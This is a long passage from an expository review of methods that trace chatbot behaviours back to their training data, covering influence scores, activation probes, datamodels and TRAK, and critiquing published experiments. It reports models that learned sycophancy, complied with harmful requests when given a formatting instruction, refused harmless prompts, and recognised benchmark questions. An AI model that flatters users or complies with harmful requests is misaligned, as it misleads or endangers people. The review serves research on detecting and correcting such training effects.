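Min and colleagues then relabeled the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. They relabeled 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as many pairs as they had planted. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on the held-out pairs, grouped by whether the labeler had preferred the shorter or longer response, or the less or more sycophantic one.

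| Training data | Shorter preferred | Longer preferred | Less sycophantic preferred | More sycophantic preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bias, no correction | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Relabeled half as many pairs as planted | 54.5% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Relabeled the same number | 59.4% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Relabeled 1.5 times as many | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
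| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

Relabeling raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the pairs where the shorter response won and by 16.4 points on those where the less sycophantic response won. With the most relabeling, accuracy on both sets was higher than with the original labels. The researchers suggest that relabeling also corrected biased labels already in Anthropic's data.

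The length results have a serious problem, because the reward models were less accurate than a coin flip. Combining the two groups gives an accuracy on all 6,121 held-out pairs of 47.1% for the planted data, 49.3% after the most relabeling and 49.0% for the original labels. The public reward model that Li and colleagues used ranked 69% of held-out pairs from Anthropic's data correctly. The model trained on the original labels picked the shorter response in about 58% of the comparisons whether or not the labeler had preferred it. Even the model trained on the planted bias picked the longer response only 47% of the time, so by these figures it had no bias toward length to correct. Either the reward model learned very little or the published accuracies contain an error.

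If the figures are right, relabeling mostly made the reward model favor short answers. This would also explain how relabeling 984 pairs could match the original labels on the short-answer comparisons, even though most of those pairs were probably not the planted ones, given an average precision of 0.237. In the eight-pair example from the influence calculation, relabeling any longer pair has the same effect on the weight for length, whether or not its label is wrong.

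The sycophancy model is more believable, with an overall accuracy of 64.2% on the planted data, 70.1% after the most relabeling and 67.9% on the original labels. But the groups are small. Relabeling half as many pairs as were planted gains 6.4 points, or 11 of 171 comparisons, and the largest gain is 28 comparisons.

Both experiments also measured success on the comparisons in the target set. The method chose pairs to relabel because their gradients matched those comparisons, so accuracy on the target set should rise even if the reward model doesn't become less sycophantic in general. A fair test would score the pairs against half of the target set and measure accuracy on the other half. It would also compare the result with relabeling the same number of pairs chosen another way, such as at random from those with a longer chosen response. The study doesn't report either of these checks.

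Accuracy may not be a sensitive enough measure in any case. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the training labels for reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, yet the usual pairwise accuracy hardly changed. The planted bias in this experiment affected only 4% to 7% of labels, though it pushed in a consistent direction.

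### What people made of the flagged pairs

The most convincing evidence comes from unaltered data. Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels, took the 100 highest-scoring pairs for each trait, and shuffled the order of the responses. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged these pairs and 100 random pairs from each training set without seeing the original labels. For each pair, they chose the more helpful and honest response or called a tie.

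| Pairs | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 highest-scoring | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 highest-scoring | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

For length, wrong labels were 3.6 times as common among the flagged pairs as among random ones, a gap much too large to be chance. The annotators judged helpfulness and honesty, not length, so this result avoids the circularity of the retraining result. In one flagged pair, a user locked out of a car asks whom to call. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, and the shorter rejected response suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

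For sycophancy, labels looked wrong only 1.7 times as often among flagged pairs as among random ones, mainly because a third of the random labels already looked wrong. These labels could be wrong for many reasons besides sycophancy, and the annotators weren't asked for a reason.

The top 100 pairs are less than 1% of the 15,000, and the rate of wrong labels is probably lower further down the ranking. Even among these 100, more than a third of the labels were right, which matters for anyone planning to relabel them all. "Wrong" here means only that a few people disagreed with the original labeler. People's preferences may be too unstable for a second opinion to settle which label is right. In an experiment by Wu, people failed to notice 91% of secret swaps of their stated preferences.

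### Correcting a labeler instead of a label

Min and colleagues also tried using influence scores to correct a labeler's habits. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both score a response by a weighted sum of HelpSteer2's human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights penalize verbosity. The researchers gave Bob five sets of random weights, all of which reward verbosity, and he agreed with Alice on about 73% of comparisons.

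They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each of his pairs against Alice's comparisons as the target set. They split the pairs at the median score and treated the higher-scoring half as probably mislabeled. A linear classifier then learned which mix of the four qualities best separated the two halves, and its weights replaced Bob's. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Both agreement and accuracy got worse when the two distance measures were used instead of influence scores. Fifty of Alice's comparisons were enough for the target set.

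Bob applies the same wrong weights to every pair, so his error is spread across the whole dataset. Calling half of his labels wrong is inaccurate, because only about a quarter disagree with Alice's, but the errors in individual scores tend to average out over 8,218 pairs. This suggests that influence scores might reveal a pattern across a dataset even when they can't reliably identify the pairs behind it. The task is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because Alice and Bob see identical quality scores, both follow a linear rule, and Bob adopts the new weights exactly.

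### Planted bias and natural bias

In a planted length pair, the chosen response is longer, and the original labeler thought it was worse. A labeler with a mild preference for long answers rarely makes that error, and the resulting bias can be spread thinly across many comparisons instead of confined to 984 known pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured such a skew toward agreement in Anthropic's data. Across 18,060 comparisons, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time, less agreeable 24.9% of the time and equally agreeable 39.6% of the time. The gap between the first two figures was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is usually right. For claims about morals or relationships, it was 14.7 points when the claim was contested but only 3.4 when it was invalid. Swapping 4% of the labels could not reproduce this pattern.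 Yang and colleagues also find that preference data isn't consistently more sycophantic than SFT data, so a sycophancy audit limited to preference pairs may miss some of the relevant data.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise traces biases in widely used reward models to skews in their training data. It adds new pairs written to penalize the biased preference, rather than searching for the pairs responsible. The new pairs reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%.

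Later tests of detection also rely mostly on planted errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains with a version of DPO that uses length and other features to estimate how likely each label is to be swapped. The estimates clearly separate swapped pairs from the rest, but the swaps follow a pattern the researchers chose. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which corrects labels during DPO, swaps each pair with the same probability, up to 30%, so the errors are unrelated to any trait.

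*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digit images while flagging under 1% of the correct ones. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the scores for wrong and correct labels overlapped much more. Influence scores similarly did worse on sycophancy than on length.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran the closest thing to an independent test on reward models, scoring comparisons between short summaries with natural labels. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst scores raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything, which was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000. Scores that left out the Hessian were about as good as random at finding harmful pairs, though better than influence scores at finding helpful ones. Because the target pairs were a random sample, the study tested whether influence scores can find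 pairs that hurt accuracy in general, not pairs that teach a particular trait. The researchers had also deleted the text being summarized, so the reward model could not learn which summary was more faithful to it.

Min and colleagues didn't use a corrected reward model to train a language model, so their study can't show whether relabeling makes a chatbot's answers shorter or less sycophantic. *RLTHF* (2025) did train language models on relabeled data, but chose the pairs by reward margin. It swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 25% of Anthropic's pairs where its reward model disagreed with the label, then ran DPO. The resulting model won 55.7% of comparisons against the SFT model, up from 51.0% with the original labels. On a summarization dataset, swapping 20% of the pairs raised the win rate from 59.4% to 60.2%. Win rates measure general quality, so these gains don't show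 whether the answers changed in length.

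## Can a model's internal activations identify the responsible comparisons?

Xiao and Aranguri's method, published in February 2026 and revised in April, ranks preference pairs by the model's activations and needs no gradients. They changed the flagged pairs in a full preference dataset, retrained the language model and, going beyond win rates, counted how often a particular behavior still appeared.

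A language model's activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Researchers have found that many broad properties of a response, such as whether it refuses a request, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Steering a model means adding a vector along that direction as it writes, which makes the property more or less likely to appear. If a trait has such a direction, training on a preference pair whose responses differ along it should push the model toward the preferred response's side.

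### From responses to directions

The calculation starts from the SFT checkpoint, which reads a prompt p followed by a response r. Let a(p, r) be the average of the activations at one layer over the tokens of the response. Each preference pair then has a vector:

pair vector = a(p, chosen) − a(p, rejected)

For a test prompt q that the SFT and DPO checkpoints answer differently, the change in behavior also has a vector:

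behavior vector = a(q, DPO response) − a(q, SFT response)

The SFT checkpoint reads both responses, including the one the DPO checkpoint wrote. Xiao and Aranguri average the behavior vectors over many test prompts where the trait appears to get a probe. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe. A score near 1 means the pair favors the change that DPO produced, and a score near −1 means it favors the opposite change.

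Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, one that is high when a response complies and one that is high when it is polite. After DPO, the model complies more and is slightly less polite, so the probe is (1.0, −0.4). A pair whose chosen response complies and whose rejected response refuses might have the vector (0.9, −0.2), which gives a score of 0.99. If the labeler had preferred the refusal, the score would be −0.99. A pair whose chosen response differs only in being more polite, with the vector (0, 0.5), scores −0.37.

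Swapping the two responses in a pair always reverses the sign of the pair's score without changing its size. The same pairs therefore rank highest for removal and for relabeling, whereas the two rankings differ for a reward model's influence scores.

The score is simpler than a DPO gradient and leaves out some of what determines a pair's effect. Like the cosine similarity between gradients, it lacks the factor 1 − σ(u). It also discards the size of the pair vector, so a pair of nearly identical responses can score as high as a pair of very different ones.

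Averaging over tokens keeps long responses from getting large vectors just because they are long, but length still affects the score. In the Spanish pair, both responses open with the same six-word sentence, from which DPO learns nothing. That sentence makes up 6 of the 68 words in the chosen response and 6 of the 14 in the rejected one, so the pair vector points away from it, with a weight of about −0.34. A shared opening counts for less in the chosen response's average whenever that response is longer, so some of the similarity between a pair and the probe may reflect length alone.

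### Clusters that nobody specified

Xiao and Aranguri also propose a search that, unlike a probe, doesn't require an auditor to know which behavior to look for. They draw random test prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and random pairs from the preference data. Then they compute the cosine similarity between every behavior vector and every pair vector, using activations from all layers. This gives a grid with one row per prompt and one column per pair.

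Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure, reorders the grid's rows and columns. It starts with each row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds the least variation within groups, and does the same for the columns. Prompts on which the model changed in similar ways end up next to each other, as do pairs that push the model in similar directions. A person then reads the prompts and pairs in each block of high similarity and decides what they have in common.

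With 350 prompts and 350 pairs from OLMo 2, one block showed the DPO model bolding headings, and another showed it giving longer replies to greetings. The Spanish pair comes from the greetings block. A third block contained harmful prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered, along with pairs in which the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. In a fourth block, the pairs had a chosen response that refuses and a rejected one that complies, and their scores on similar prompts were negative.

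Xiao and Aranguri checked the two style changes separately. Replies to 16 short greetings grew from about 20 to about 34 tokens, and bold markers became roughly six times as frequent. They saw the same blocks when they repeated the clustering on eight larger samples. On OLMo 3, a later model from the same developer, the clustering pointed to harmful role-play requests, and the share of harmful responses to those prompts rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. But they never retrained without the pairs in the greetings block, so the only evidence that those pairs lengthened the replies is a similarity score.

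The search will also miss behaviors that depend on few pairs. If 300 pairs out of 378,341 taught a habit, a random sample of 350 would contain any of them only about a quarter of the time. According to the paper, the method surfaced the harmful behavior that the paper goes on to study. But in the companion post, Xiao and Aranguri write that they first noticed the behavior in a set of user prompts with an unusual format, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

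### A retraining test on OLMo 2

The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refuses nearly every harmful request. The DPO checkpoint usually does too, but it sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of that kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, drew 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the responses were harmful. A person who labeled 500 of them agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6%. The rate of harmful responses rose from close to zero before DPO to 7.63% after it. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, it reached 25%.

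To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri needed prompts that isolate the behavior. A Grok model from xAI wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and both checkpoints answered each one 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without. Only 150 requests drew harmful responses from the DPO checkpoint with the instruction but drew none in the other three conditions. The researchers averaged the behavior vectors of these 150 requests.

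They then chose the best layer, layer 20, by steering the SFT checkpoint with the probe. Adding the probe there raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction, but barely changed it on prompts without one. The probe therefore captures something more specific to this behavior than general harmfulness. When they used the DPO checkpoint's own activations for its responses, steering raised the rate to only 19%.

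They compared the activation ranking with three others. The first came from LESS, the gradient method, with the same 150 prompts as its target set. The second ranked pairs by how much more toxic GPT-5-mini rated the chosen response than the rejected one. The third was random. For each ranking, they removed or relabeled the top pairs and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. The table gives the rate of harmful responses afterward, compared with 7.63% for the unmodified data.

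| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Language-model judge | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |
| Relabel 3,000 | 7.68% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 6.38% |
| Relabel 12,000 | 5.16% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 6.33% |
| Relabel 30,000 | 4.96% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 1.66% |

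The activation ranking gave the best results at 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, where removing the pairs reduced the behavior by 63% and relabeling them reduced it by 78%. With 3,000 removals, though, LESS and the judge did clearly better, and the judge did so without seeing any example of the behavior.

The random column shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Removing a few percent of the pairs at random should hardly matter, yet the rates ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. The published confidence intervals, at most half a point either way, come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. A gap of less than a point between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. By that standard, the three informed rankings are tied at 12,000 removals, and activations lead the judge only slightly at 30,000.

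Random relabeling, unlike random removal, did reduce the behavior. Relabeling 30,000 pairs at random brought the rate down to 4.96%, almost half of the reduction that the activation ranking achieved with the same number. This is probably because swapped labels contradict the rest of the data and weaken everything DPO teaches, which leaves the model closer to the SFT checkpoint, where the behavior was nearly absent. The activation ranking's 1.66% should therefore be compared with 4.96%, not 7.63%. With 12,000 relabeled pairs, the activation ranking did worse than random choice.

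Xiao and Aranguri suggest that activations work better at scale because gradients measure a local sensitivity that becomes noisy further down the ranking. The removal results fit this explanation, since LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, but the relabeling results don't, since LESS improved sharply at 12,000 and kept that improvement. The table covers only one behavior and one set of training runs, so it doesn't show which ranking is better in general.

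### How concentrated was the cause?

The five pairs with the highest activation scores are clearly connected to the trait, since in each one the chosen response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refuses. Further down the ranking there is no natural cutoff, because the scores of all 378,341 pairs form a roughly bell-shaped curve centered near zero, with no separate group at the top. Removing 30,000 pairs left the rate at 2.86%, well above the SFT level, so either the remaining cause is spread over other pairs or the ranking misses some of the responsible ones.

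The five lowest-scoring pairs have the opposite pattern, in which the chosen response refuses. One of these refusals is hard to defend, because the user only wants a sarcastic review of a children's television show. This suggests that the probe partly measures refusal in general, whether appropriate or not.

The side effects are consistent with that. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the DPO model wrongly refused 6.8% of prompts. Relabeling 30,000 pairs raised this to between 8.8% and 11.2%, depending on the ranking. The increases after removing pairs were smaller and mostly within the margin of error.

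Relabeling also lowered math scores. The DPO model solved 72.5% of GSM8K problems, and every version trained with 30,000 relabeled pairs solved between 68.2% and 69.4%. Scores fell as much when the pairs were chosen at random as when they were chosen by the informed rankings, so the loss seems to depend on how many labels were swapped, not which ones. Removing 30,000 pairs left the score at about 72% or 73% under every ranking. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, didn't fall under either treatment.

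Once the probe is built, scoring all the pairs takes 12 hours on an H100 GPU and costs about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language-model judge. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which took 3.2 million responses, each rated by GPT-5-mini. The judge's ranking needed about 757,000 ratings, so at the same price per rating, rating those responses would cost about $2,100, not counting the cost of generating them. LESS needs the same prompts, so the probe is still cheaper than LESS. The judge doesn't need them and may be the cheapest of the three for a single trait, though a probe built from fewer trial prompts might be cheaper.

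### Removing whole source models

The responses in the OLMo 2 data come from 20 language models, which allows coarser attribution by source model. For each source model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair that contained a response from any of the four models with the highest shares and retrained.

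Removing the four source models the probe selected lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.33%. A variant of the method compares each pair with the 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Removing the four models it selected lowered the rate to 1.17%, the lowest in the study, while the math score held up at 74.2%. The rate was 3.28% after removing the models selected by LESS and 3.03% after removing those selected by the judge.

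These results are hard to compare because the removals differ in size. The four models that the best variant selected wrote about 93,000 of the chosen responses, a quarter of the dataset, and the removal also took out pairs in which they wrote the rejected response. The four models that the judge selected wrote about 32,000. Removing more data would probably reduce the behavior more, whichever models wrote it, and the study reports no control that removes four models at random.

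The overrepresentation was also modest. The top 3,000 pairs are 0.8% of the data, and they included 1.87% of the chosen responses from InternLM-2.5-20B, the most overrepresented source under the probe. Different rankings selected different sets of four sources. Dropping a source is still a useful option for a developer, because it is easier than sorting through hundreds of thousands of pairs and did not measurably reduce math performance.

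### Attributing to a concept instead of an example

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organization FAR.AI, connects activation scores to influence functions. It starts from a weakness of target sets. When the target is a specific response, influence functions often favor training examples that share its wording or topic. For example, a flattering reply about a poem may lead to other texts about poems rather than other flattery.

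They therefore replace the loss on the target response with the strength of a concept. Let v be a direction that represents the concept in one layer. The strength of the concept on a text x is the dot product v · a(x), and c is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The influence of a training example with gradient g is then

score = −c · H⁻¹ g

This is the ordinary influence formula with c in place of t. Because the target is a concept rather than a loss, a positive score means the example strengthens the trait.

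Three simplifications turn this into an activation score. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves a plain comparison of two gradients. Each gradient reaches the parameters through the activations, and if we assume that a push on the activations of one text has the same effect on those of another, the parameters drop out. What remains is how far a training step would push the activations along v. That push runs roughly from the response the model would have written toward the one in the training data, which gives

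projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

(The published derivation omits the minus sign, without which this last step would point the wrong way.) Leaving out the model's own response gives an even simpler score, v · a(training response), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. This score can be high for a response the model would have written anyway, and training on such a response changes the model little.

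The pair vector in the OLMo 2 study has the form of a projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own. The derivation gives some reason to expect such scores to work, but it also shows that they ignore the curvature of the loss and any variation in how the parameters affect different texts.

Projection difference comes from work on persona vectors by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. It automatically generates responses with and without the trait, then takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. Developers can use the resulting vector to flag individual training examples that are likely to strengthen the trait, including some that filters based on a language model's judgment miss. They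 can also add the vector during training so that the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Kowal and colleagues tested all of these scores by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half deliberately contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong math solutions, depending on the dataset. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A language model rated the results for sycophancy and a trait labeled "evil". For the "evil" trait in Qwen, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence worked better on all four datasets than using ordinary influence functions. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on the opinion and medical datasets.

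The harmful effect was concentrated enough that training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 out of 100 to about 10. In contrast, an older study of image classifiers, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), found that no small group of examples was essential for concepts that models learn in ordinary training. The planted data probably explains much of the difference, since half of each fine-tuning dataset was built to be bad.

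Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to fit the Hessian. The faster scores worked well when the training data resembled the questions used to test for the trait, but were much less reliable when it didn't. On the incorrect math solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The FAR.AI summary therefore recommends gradient-based scores when the training data and test questions differ greatly, and activation scores when they are similar.

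The one test without planted data used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a capability score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same capability score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale. A more important limitation is that every experiment in the study used supervised fine-tuning on single responses, so the study doesn't show how Concept Influence would perform on preference pairs.

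### Predicting the effect before training

The OLMo 2 study needed a finished DPO model to define the behavior, but a developer would prefer to know before training what a dataset will teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that is building the method into its model development platform, Silico, and offering customers early access. Aranguri and Kowal co-wrote the paper, so the main studies of activation methods are less independent than they look.

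The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as religious scripture or a polite refusal. Bhalla and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, then ran the preference pairs through it.

The method groups features that tend to be active together, and groups the preference pairs by topic according to which features appear in either response. Within each topic, it measures how much more often a group of features is active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, then subtracts the same measure for the rest of the dataset. It keeps only results with the same sign in two separate halves of the data. A large positive value predicts that DPO will make the model express those features more on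 that topic.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from a type of prompt and identifies the features the labels favor there, had an R² of 0.58. The researchers attribute the drop to rare prompt types, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

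The 0.9 is impressive, but it doesn't show which pairs caused a trait. It concerns predictions about groups of features across the whole dataset, and these can be right even if no particular pair matters much. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, so the figure doesn't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of requests.

Subtracting the rest of the dataset hides length bias that is consistent across the dataset. Suppose features for friendly closing remarks favor the chosen response by 0.30 among greetings and by 0.25 everywhere else. The score for greetings is only 0.05, although the model will probably learn to add such remarks to everything. Bhalla and colleagues subtract on purpose, because longer chosen responses activate more features of every kind. But the list is meant to show what the model will learn, and a consistent preference for length will rank low in it.

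### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data to see whether they could remove them. To plant a habit of mentioning goblins, they rewrote the SFT responses for 5% of prompts to include goblins, and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with goblins only in the chosen response. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to benchmark questions. They planted four broader traits in the same way: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict.

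They then repeated the training with four countermeasures:

- **Token filtering** leaves out the tokens that express the trait.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts from a response's implicit reward an amount proportional to how strongly the response shows the trait.
- **Steering** adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for the trait to the training prompt, so that the model associates the trait with being asked.

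All four reduced the goblins substantially. Token filtering was less reliable for the broader traits, which don't depend on particular words.

Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents this as proof that the method can find and fix a known fault. The paper gives better evidence for fixing the fault than for finding it, because the researchers knew the trait in advance and built its direction from separate examples written to show it. The experiment also didn't test whether the method picks out the planted pairs, because deleting exactly those pairs would have restored the original dataset.

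### Where correction was only partial

The unplanted faults were harder to remove than the planted ones. The prompt-based search found pairs that reward flattering replies to nonsensical physics theories, links to invented web pages on sensitive topics, recognition of benchmark questions, and a strange genre of fan fiction. All four behaviors became stronger after DPO. The best countermeasure for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even these links stayed above their pre-DPO level.

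Deleting preference pairs may not be enough to remove a behavior, as the fan fiction example shows. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the pairs that matched the genre, but DPO still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar material in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behavior during SFT, and that other, related preference pairs amplified it. On that account, an auditor who looked only at the preference pairs would have missed the stage where the model learned the behavior.

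Correlated traits are also hard to separate. Most methods tested for reducing one formatting habit, such as bold text, also reduced emoji, tables and other formatting. That is fine for someone who wants less of all of them, but it means that a probe for bold text may detect decorated text in general and flag pairs for their emoji or tables.

Results were better for refusals. DPO on Dolci, like DPO on the OLMo 2 data, made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping with a stronger penalty can also push the model beyond where the data alone would leave it, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning something.

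Work by other researchers gives a partial check on the predictions. In Goodfire's tests, general sycophancy changed little after DPO on Dolci, and the search found few sycophantic pairs outside physics. Blank and colleagues tested how models respond when a user pushes back on a correct answer, and found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. The two groups trained different models and measured sycophancy differently, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a developer would want a prediction to catch a change that large. Fel and colleagues found that removing 30,000 OLMo 3 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced the trait only slightly, so activation scores didn't locate its source either.

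## How well do the scores predict what retraining does?

When deleting the flagged pairs barely changes a trait, the scores may have flagged the wrong pairs, or the trait may come from many pairs that each have a small effect, too many for a short list to capture. One retraining test can't distinguish these explanations. A more thorough check is to retrain many times on different subsets of the data and compare each result with what the scores predicted. Researchers have mostly done this with small image classifiers, because those train in seconds.

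### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, skip gradients altogether and learn the effect of the data from experiments. They choose a test example and an outcome, such as how strongly a classifier favors the right answer for one photograph. They draw a random half of the training set, train a new model on it and record the outcome. After many repetitions they fit a linear formula:

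predicted outcome = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over every training example i in the subset

This formula is the datamodel for that test example. Its only input is which training examples were in the subset, not their contents. The weight wᵢ, which serves as example i's attribution score, estimates how much including that example raises the outcome, averaged over random choices of the other examples. The method doesn't require the loss to be convex or the model to have reached a minimum.

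The fit has one weight per training example, so it needs a further assumption. Ilyas and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on only part of the training set, and they add a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, using 300,000 models trained on random halves. The datamodels' predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outcome of actually training on them. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data), chosen by their datamodel weights, was enough to make models misclassify the test image. When the researchers mislabeled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

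Each of those models took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so all 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours, and the same models were reused for every test image. At ten hours per DPO run, 300,000 runs would take one machine about 340 years. In their retraining tests, Min and colleagues, Xiao and Aranguri, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias changed the preference data according to a ranking and retrained a few times. None of them fitted a datamodel to a reward model or a DPO run.

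The sparsity penalty would also be a poor fit for length bias. If a hundred thousand pairs each contribute a little, the penalty will set most of their weights to zero. A coarser datamodel might work better. With one weight for each of the 20 source models in the OLMo 2 data, perhaps a hundred DPO runs would be enough. Developers could reduce compute further by fitting the datamodel on a small model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently across scales, although the evidence on preference pairs suggests choosing a small model from the same family.

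### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a substitute that takes less compute and is designed to need only a handful of trained models. The method approximates the network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, with each example's gradient as its features. Random projection shortens the gradients. The approximate model is then a logistic regression, and statisticians have long had an accurate formula for how leaving out one example changes such a model. That formula is close to the influence function, but the projected gradients are short enough that TRAK can invert the curvature matrix directly. Averaging over several trained models makes the scores less dependent on any one run.

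A reward model suits this scheme unusually well because its loss, −log σ(m), is already that of a logistic regression, with the margin m as the output and the difference d between the two responses' gradients as the features. Park and colleagues tested the scheme on image classifiers, models that match images with text, and language models of up to 300 million parameters, but not on preference data.

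The linear datamodeling score has become a common way to compare attribution methods. It predicts the outcome of training on a subset by adding up the attribution scores of the subset's examples, as if they were datamodel weights. Researchers draw many random subsets, train a model on each, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance.

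Suppose a method estimates how many words each of six preference pairs adds to a model's reply to "hello": A adds 4, B adds 2, C adds 1, D adds none, E removes 1 and F removes 3. We train five models, each on three of the pairs.

| Pairs in the subset | Sum of scores | Words in the reply after training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 3 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
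| A, C, F | 2 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, F | 0 | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | −4 | 19 | 5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7. The full score averages this correlation over many test examples.

On an image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels by this measure, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence functions and measures of similarity scored much lower. Park and colleagues remark that matches chosen by similarity often look convincing, but similarity predicted little about retraining in their experiments.

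The score has two limitations for tracing traits. It depends only on the order of the outcomes, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still get a perfect 1. It also uses random subsets, which barely differ in a diffuse signal, one spread across many pairs. If the longer response wins in 55% of 378,341 pairs, it will nearly always win in 54.8% to 55.2% of a random half of them. The retrained models would all learn about the same length bias, and the differences between them would be mostly noise. A low score could not then be used to judge the attribution method. Testing for a diffuse cause requires subsets chosen to differ in it, for example in how often the longer response wins.

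### What damping does to the answer

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with retraining on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a tiny network that sorts flowers by their measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Modern language models are far wider and deeper than these networks.

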